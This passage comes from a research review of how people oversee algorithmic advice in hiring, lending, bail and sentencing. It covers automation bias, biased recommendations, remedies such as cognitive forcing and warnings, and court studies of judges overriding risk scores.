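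Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions from a less accurate tool. The figures suggest another explanation for the disappointing results with the stronger tool, which is that recruiters overrode it too often. They would have been right in 85 percent of cases if they had always followed it, but they overrode it in about a quarter of cases and were right in only 74 percent. From these figures, roughly 30 percent of their overrides were right, compared with about half of the overrides of the weaker tool. Overrides chosen at random would have been right 15 percent of the time with the stronger tool and 25 percent with the weaker one. Both groups therefore did about twice as well as chance, but most overrides of the stronger tool were still wrong, so overriding it lowered accuracy. An employer who cares only about accuracy would do better to discourage overrides than to buy a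 worse tool.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker tool. They gained less than their colleagues from the perfect tool because they were more willing to rely on their own judgement even when there were no mistakes to correct.

### Biased advice in hiring

Dell'Acqua measured how often a tool was wrong, but employers also need to know what happens when its errors favour one group. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports what the researchers call the largest experiment so far on decisions people make with racially biased AI. It covered 528 people, 1,526 scenarios and 16 occupations.

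The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The participants were not HR professionals, though about 39 percent reported a little experience hiring or managing employees. In the analysis, this experience did not help explain their choices.

In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of these were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Candidates' names and membership of student and community groups indicated their race. The fifth candidate had a CV for a different occupation, which was included to check that participants were paying attention. Half the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. The researchers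 had an AI system write the work histories, asked other people to rate them, and kept the four most similar in quality for each job.

The advice was a green tick or a red cross next to each candidate. Participants first chose without advice, then worked through three scenarios with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. The moderate bias matched or reversed the preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models. Severely biased advice showed a tick for both candidates of one race and for nobody else.

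Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group, by picking either two white candidates and one other or one white candidate and two others. The table shows how likely participants were to pick two white candidates.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
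| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, they favoured each group about as often as the tool did. With severely biased advice, they chose mostly candidates from the favoured group in about 90 percent of cases for high-status jobs, whichever race the tool favoured.

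For high-status jobs, severely biased advice raised white candidates' share of interviews from about 50 percent to 63 percent. This share is separate from the 90 percent figure. It could not exceed 67 percent, because even a participant who followed the advice completely had to give the third place to someone the tool had rejected. The increase is still large for a tool that added no information about who was better qualified.

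The equal qualifications also help explain the participants' behaviour, since someone with four similar CVs and four minutes has little reason to reject a recommendation and may not notice a racial pattern within a single scenario. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would follow advice that the CV plainly contradicted. In the Dutch surveys, where a written evaluation did contradict the score, most people ignored the score. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between these experiments. People seem to use advice to break ties and to disregard it when they have a reason of their own. A biased tool could still affect many hiring decisions, because close calls are common.

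Participants' opinions of the tool did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Those who rated the advice as poor still moved strongly towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs when the advice severely favoured those candidates. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 percent when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as ticks for white candidates in high-status jobs, but by 49 percent when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist bias more easily when it is obvious. They also argue that biased advice reduces people's autonomy because it influences them in ways they cannot see. These comparisons were exploratory, so the results are tentative.

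The experiment also included an *implicit association test*, which many employers use in unconscious bias training. Participants sort words and faces or names into categories as fast as they can by pressing keys. If someone is quicker when "white" shares a key with high-status words than when "Black" does, this is taken as a sign that they associate white people with status. Some participants took the test before seeing any CVs, and the others took it afterwards.

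People who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13 percent higher. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came in low-status jobs, for which people chose Asian candidates about 13 percent less. The test's effect varied significantly with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so both 13 percent figures are only trends. It is also unclear whether the test made people more resistant to the tool, because the researchers report no significant variation with the kind of advice. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from the reminder about stereotypes.

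Participants made unbiased choices without advice, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that people taking surveys may hide prejudice to look good. Real recruiters could be more biased on their own than these participants were, and then a neutral tool might improve their decisions.

### Combining the results of many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, on topics ranging from medical diagnosis to fake reviews. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different scales can be compared. A value around 0.2 is small and one around 0.5 is medium.

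People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do in most decisions about bail, loans and interviews.

People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting bird pictures were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The researchers suggest that people who are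 good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

If a risk tool predicts better than the judge who uses it, these averages suggest that the two together will do better than the judge alone but worse than the tool alone. This is a rough expectation, because results varied enormously between experiments. The pooled studies measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, and a court may have other reasons to keep a judge.

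### Stakes, case files and practice

In all these experiments, a bad decision had little consequence for the participant and usually none for anyone else. Wilson's participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and Sele and Chugunova's earned an average bonus of about 6 Swiss francs. A judge may be more careful when a real person could go to jail, but may also be more afraid of being blamed for ignoring a warning. Experiments without real consequences cannot show which effect is stronger.

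The files also contained little information. Wilson's CVs did not even give the dates of earlier jobs, and participants could not phone a referee or question a candidate. They therefore had less private information than most professionals, which probably makes people look less useful as reviewers than they can be. It may also have made participants more deferential, because they had little besides the algorithm's advice to rely on.

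Finally, participants had little chance to learn. Those in the Dutch surveys made one decision, Wilson's made four, and Sele and Chugunova's made twenty but never found out whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that the overall picture is too pessimistic because most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling them the outcome. Studies that included such feedback had somewhat better results, though the reanalysis calls this finding tentative and recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

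The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment received feedback on twelve applications but still overrode the stronger tool far too often afterwards. Twelve cases may be too few to learn from. Many professionals decide thousands, but their feedback is incomplete. A lender, for example, sees which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

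## Experiments on ways to improve human review

Researchers have tried many ways to help reviewers reject bad advice, but it is harder to do this without making them reject good advice as well. Suppose a tool is right in 75 of 100 cases, and reviewers follow it 80 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. They accept 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations and reject 15 of the 75 right ones. Their manager then tells them to be more sceptical, and they follow the tool 60 percent of the time, still without telling right from wrong. They accept only 15 wrong recommendations but reject 30 right ones. If each case has two possible answers, their accuracy falls from 65 to 55 percent.

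A remedy improves judgement only if it reduces deference to wrong advice more than it reduces deference to right advice. Many experiments report only the change in deference to wrong advice.

### Explanations

An explanation usually lists the facts that counted most towards an output, or shows similar past cases. In theory, a judge who sees that a score rests partly on a missed hearing can check whether the defendant really missed it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared advice alone with advice accompanied by one or both kinds of explanation, and found no evidence that explanations improved reliance in any of these combinations. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations brought no further improvement over predictions alone.

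Explanations can also do harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when they were given a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. If so, an explanation would help only if it made errors easy to spot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment that fits this view, in which explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while showing sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the others. A link to the court record behind each entry may therefore help a judge more than a chart of the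 formula's weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An employer that requires a written reason for every override, but none for agreement, creates the same kind of obstacle.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

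Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the algorithm's advice can compare the two. Asking for their view first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts quick, automatic judgement and makes people think. Doctors use similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75 percent of meals. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Those who decided first could then revise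 their answer.

The table shows how participants did at choosing what to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the first two.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

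Forcing reduced deference to wrong advice from 64 to 48 percent, but overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants also rejected more good advice. Their accuracy rose 19 points on meals where the AI was wrong and fell about 5 points where it was right. Because right advice was three times as common, the two effects nearly cancelled out. If a tool were wrong only one time in ten, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Forcing therefore makes most sense where a tool is often wrong or its errors are especially serious.

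The experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to the other two forcing designs, which did about as well. The forcing designs were also less convenient, since participants found them more complex. Buçinca and colleagues add that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort. This is true of the complete answer, which included the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these participants' share of correct complete answers from 2 to 11 percent, while the others' rise from 3 to 6 percent could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing what to remove.

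An experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) is more relevant to parole boards because it tested decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among its 373 participants. In *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) describes another drawback of deciding first, which is that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, even when the advice is better. Barot thinks the arrangement works best when the reviewer is still unsure.

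### Showing uncertainty

In one of the ordinary designs tested by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw an explanation and, whenever the AI was uncertain, a message giving its percentage confidence. They did no better than participants who saw only the explanation, although a statement of uncertainty should direct reviewers to the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong.

Mishra and colleagues tested a less direct signal. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment from photographs with one from technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers set the advice to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

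Participants who saw the two assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree made no difference. The share of decisions in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice went up, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance. It went up because participants followed more advice and most of the advice was right, not because they had become better at spotting errors.

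Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable here because it contained no information. A well-calibrated confidence figure would be informative, so the experiment does not rule out that better displays could help. But it shows that people can treat a reassuring signal as proof without knowing whether it means anything.

### Warnings, training and accountability

Employers can also warn recruiters that a tool makes mistakes, or tell them that they, the recruiters, are responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested both messages in *Check the box!*, a study at the University of Graz in Austria. The 93 participants were mostly psychology students, with an average age of 23, and only ten had experience in human resources.

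Each participant selected applicants for two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. Half the participants saw a single percentage, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

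All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Result | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
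|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, marketing job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, psychosocial job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of 5, marketing job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, psychosocial job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. The warned group checked detailed pages more, but the difference was statistically significant only for the marketing job. For the psychosocial job, it spent significantly longer on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. None of the differences in correct choices was significant, but the warned group rated its own decisions 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for the group with basic instructions.

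Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings to improve decisions, partly because participants who checked more also chose better. But more capable or motivated students may do both, so the correlation does not show that checking caused the better choices. The direct comparison between participants with and without a warning does not support the recommendation, but it is not strong evidence against warnings either, because the task was easy and most participants scored near the maximum. The form of the rating made no difference to whether participants chose correctly.

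Training may work better if people experience a system's errors themselves. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which participants who had encountered failures during training later checked more and relied on the system less. But relying on a system less does not necessarily mean judging better. In a flight simulation, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did perform better than those with no such instruction.

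The responsibility notice made participants feel more responsible but did not significantly change their checking or choices. But in another flight simulation, holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any laboratory already expect someone to evaluate them, so a notice adds little. They also cite research in which people did better when held responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when held responsible only for the outcome.

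At work, the effect of accountability depends on what the organisation rewards. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. Its managers set targets for the number of debt notices and held employees accountable for meeting them, but not for the accuracy of each debt. Many employees processed the notices without reviewing them properly.

### Professionals with fair and biased tools

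Students and online workers may be poor substitutes for professionals in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the experiments it reviewed and none in four others, all of which used experts on tasks that matched their work.

The largest test with professionals in lending and hiring comes from the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

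To create applicants with known results, the researchers first gave 528 members of the public two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two of these applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The HR staff earned money according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and the bankers according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

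About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third used a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" tool that took both into account, strongly favouring men and, to a somewhat lesser extent, Germans. The instructions warned this group that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the generic one, and did not follow either very closely. Even when a tool clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the tool, but they earned no more than those who decided alone. The tools' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants.

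Without a tool, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic tool, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They therefore showed less gender bias with the fair tool than with the generic one. Even weak deference to the generic tool was enough to reverse their gender preference, despite the warning.

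This explains why two accurate official summaries of the experiment seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that reviewers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow an unfair tool as a fair one. The experiment does not test the effect of explanations, because both tools displayed them. It also cannot isolate the effect of the warning, because everyone with the generic tool received it.

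Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from among the professionals. These participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the profession, but their answers suggest that simply telling reviewers to "use your judgement" leaves them unsure what to do.

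The professionals thought they were better than an AI at assessing an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore suggest exploring ways to base overrides on factors that only people can judge, and to review the overrides for bias. This guidance would target wrong overrides without discouraging overrides in general, but the experiment did not test it.

### A second reviewer

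Under the *four-eyes principle*, a second person checks the decision. The EDPS distinguishes between a colleague who reviews the first person's decision and one who assesses the case without knowing what the first person decided. Independent assessment keeps the first opinion from influencing the second, but a score that both people have seen can still influence both. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

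A court or company that adds a second reviewer pays for twice the work but may gain little, even if the two reviewers are fully independent. The reviewer in the earlier example made 60 right overrides and 40 wrong ones, which cut a tool's errors from 150 to 130 in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose a colleague has the same ability and makes unrelated mistakes. If either reviewer can override the tool alone, they catch more of its errors but also reject more good advice, and about 132 errors remain. If both must agree to an override, about 128 remain.

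The second person may be better used to settle disagreements. Barot describes an arrangement in which a reviewer and an AI decide separately, and another expert or a panel resolves any conflict, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. This concentrates effort on the disputed cases, but it helps only if the expert or panel can tell which answer is right.

### Planted errors

Airport security offers a way to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS describes this as a model for overseeing automated decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in hiring tools and pointing out any that recruiters miss.

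Planting errors to test reviewers transfers best to mistakes with a clear answer, such as another person's conviction in a defendant's file or a missing licence that a hiring tool has overlooked. A wrong estimate of risk is harder to plant, because nobody can be sure whether a particular defendant would have returned to court. The organisation must also remove every planted error before the decision takes effect, and count how often reviewers reject files without planted errors, because someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

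## Trials and court records of judges who see risk scores

Studies of real judges avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but researchers often cannot tell whether a judge's decision was right.

### The missing outcomes

Court records show how defendants behave before trial only if a judge releases them. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, in which the decision under study determines which cases have a known outcome.

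If judges detain defendants because of information the tool does not record, such as a threat to a witness, those defendants will be riskier than released defendants with the same score. A researcher who assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike will then underestimate the judges' skill.

When cases are randomly assigned to judges, researchers can estimate how many defendants would miss court or be arrested again if everyone were released. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random. The strict judge releases 70, and 7 of them (10 percent) miss court or are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 90, and 13 of them (14 percent) do. The two groups of defendants are alike on average, so the lenient judge's results help show how people the strict judge would have detained behave when released. A straight line through the two judges' results gives an estimate of about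 17 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. With dozens of judges, some of whom release nearly everybody, the line does not have to extend far beyond the data.

Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten judges did worse than an algorithm, but this finding depends on an assumption about the detained defendants, whose outcomes are unknown. Without that assumption, they could have said only that the share was between 0 and 98 percent.

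Another difficulty is that judges may have aims other than prediction, especially at sentencing. Bail is easier to study because the law in many places limits the judge to two questions, whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime.

### A benchmark from simulation

Hopes for risk tools in bail rest largely on a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning algorithm on past bail cases and asked what would have happened if it had made the decisions. According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm could have cut crime (here mostly missed hearings) by up to 24.7 percent, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without an increase in crime.

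The simulation also suggests where judges go wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest people. Judges tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious ones as dangerous. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits consistently.

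Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred gave better results than the judges alone. Whether replacing every decision also gave better results depended on how much weight one gives to each kind of error.

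Both studies compare a judge with an algorithm that makes the decisions alone. No court works this way, so the figures are better read as an upper limit on what the algorithm's advice could achieve if judges followed all of it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk tool with real judges, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the defendant's PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. In all cases the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and in some the lawyers also described the defendant's job, family and record.

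The recommendation was either a *signature bond*, where the defendant goes home on a signed promise to return, or *cash bail*, where he must first deposit money. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and 69.9 percent without it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and only the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) can count as deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the advice followed it 70 percent of the time, but this appears to be the figure for the cases in which judges did not see it.

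Imai and colleagues report little effect on decisions because the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. The counts in Ben-Michael's paper show two opposite changes that nearly cancel out in that overall rate.

| Recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges who saw the printout were more lenient when it recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended cash bail, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. The tool may also influence judges more than the comparison shows, because a judge who sees the printout in half of all cases can learn what it would probably recommend in the others.

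Because of the missing outcomes, the researchers could not calculate the error rate in either group, but random assignment let them calculate the difference between the two and so test whether the decisions improved. They could count the released defendants who missed court, but not the defendants who had to post cash bail and would have returned without it. The number of these uncounted errors equals the number of defendants who would have returned on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did return. The first number is unknown, but it is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when the groups are compared.

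In the published counts for missed hearings, 23.1 percent of all defendants received a signature bond and missed court when the judge had no printout, and 51.6 percent received one and returned. With the printout, the figures were 23.3 and 51.1 percent. Visible errors therefore rose by 0.2 percentage points and hidden errors by about 0.6, so the printout made decisions slightly worse, by less than one point in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for any of the outcomes.

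The tool may still affect accuracy. On the raw counts, the margin of error for missed hearings is roughly 7 percentage points either way, so the trial can rule out a large effect but not a modest improvement or decline.

Imai and colleagues also found that the printout may have made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They describe this result as only suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

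The tool alone did worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its recommendations. Its error rate was significantly higher for missed hearings and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended or missed a hearing. A large language model that the researchers tried in the judge's place also did worse.

The trial and the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues address different questions, although their results seem to conflict. The trial compares judges' decisions with recommendations based on both the tool and the county's cut-off. Those recommendations were for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges without the printout imposed it in 25 percent. If every error counts equally, cash bail is a mistake unless the defendant is more likely than not to misbehave. Only about 31 percent of those released on a signature bond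 missed a hearing, so a judge who never imposed cash bail would probably have beaten both the tool and the real judges on this measure. The finding is a good argument against the county's cut-off, but much weaker evidence about whether the PSA ranks people correctly.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a strict cut-off cannot count against the tool. Their study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic. The city built its own tool, which adds up points to give each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for new arrests and another for missed hearings. A 6 for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain.

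The 62 judges overrode 12 percent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended release for most people, they overrode it in 18 percent of all cases.

At the judges' existing release rates, these overrides raised the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Most of the nine in ten judges who did worse than the algorithm also did no better than chance. These judges, an estimated 69 percent of all judges, could have released the same number of people by lottery without more misconduct. The estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could easily be half of the judges or nearly all of them.

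A simpler comparison also suggests that the detained defendants were no riskier than those released. Among the people whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. The estimates are not precise enough to show that the detained defendants were safer.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Their success does not look like luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges ranged from strict to lenient in how often they released defendants, and they generally had smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict who would do well. Only a past career in the police did, and judges with that background were about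 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. What set them apart was the use of private information, such as a pretrial officer's note that a defendant posed a threat to somebody. Angelova and colleagues found several differences:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little weight to the officer's warnings, which predict more.
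- They set money bail more often. The better judges more often required treatment for addiction or counselling.
- After a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges began to detain more low-risk people. Misconduct did not detectably change.
- In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford to pay.

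These contrasts are tentative. The results for individual judges are noisy, so the researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Some judges in that group were probably no better than the algorithm.

Judges in this court generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. A judge has little opportunity to gather private information in such a hearing. Overrides might be better in a court where the defence lawyer can explain that a missed hearing fell on the day of a funeral. Angelova's results therefore give a strong reason to restrict or retrain judges in courts like this one, but a weaker reason elsewhere.

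The judges could also have had aims that the researchers did not measure, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and also weighted each offence by its cost to society. The results were similar each time.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

Judges who see a risk score usually see a recommendation too, so it is hard to tell which one affects their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case in Kentucky where the recommendation was added later. Pretrial officers there were already telling judges by phone whether defendants were low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The formula for the score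 stayed the same, and high-risk defendants received no recommendation.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were not required to post money bail. Afterwards, that share rose 15 percentage points, or about half, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants.

Part of this rise may have come from the scores themselves, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently not asked about before. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. Those with 13 points were labelled moderate and those with 14 were labelled high, although their risk was almost the same. Before the law, defendants with 13 points were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. After it, the gap was 12.7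 percentage points. If all judges were already using the risk levels before the law, the increase of 6.2 percentage points is the effect of the recommendation.

To allow for judges who had not used the risk levels before 2011, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk. People on both sides of it received the same recommendation, so any change there after 2011 must reflect greater use of the risk levels. The comparison suggests that judges had already used them in about 80 percent of cases. With this correction, the effect of the recommendation at the upper boundary is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 percent of people just above that boundary avoided money bail, this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

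The law even affected cases where the score could give the judge no new information. Among people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, the share who avoided money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is blame. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

The harms weighed here are to the judge's own reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 30 percent chance of misconduct if released without bail and a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets bail. If the judge rates the harm from misconduct at 10 and the harm from detention at 4, the expected harm is 3 from release and 2 from setting bail, so the judge sets bail. Now suppose the state recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, so the harm from misconduct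 falls to, say, 6. The expected harm from release drops to 1.8, and the judge releases the defendant even though the judge's opinion of him has not changed.

The data fit this account but do not show what judges were thinking. The recommendation was also part of a statute, and judges may have been respecting the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Any of these explanations would mean that the recommendation influenced decisions by some means other than better prediction.

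Elections provide more evidence that a judge's own position matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. These judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra deference seems to have protected judges more than the public.

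The two studies raise a problem for courts that want to keep judges accountable. Public pressure made judges defer more to harsh advice, and a recommendation to release may have made them more lenient by protecting them from blame, but neither required them to learn anything about the defendant.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges often overrode the tool and that its recommendations lost influence over time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, an offender's age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient departures from the advice, and Black offenders received longer sentences than the advice alone would predict.

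A judge who departs from the score to spare a young offender may accept that young people reoffend more often but still think they deserve less blame, which is a legitimate concern at sentencing. A legitimate reason for the pattern by race is much harder to find. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest it may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. This estimate is less certain than the bail results because it assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released offenders with the same score. If Virginia's judges had useful information that the tool lacked, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

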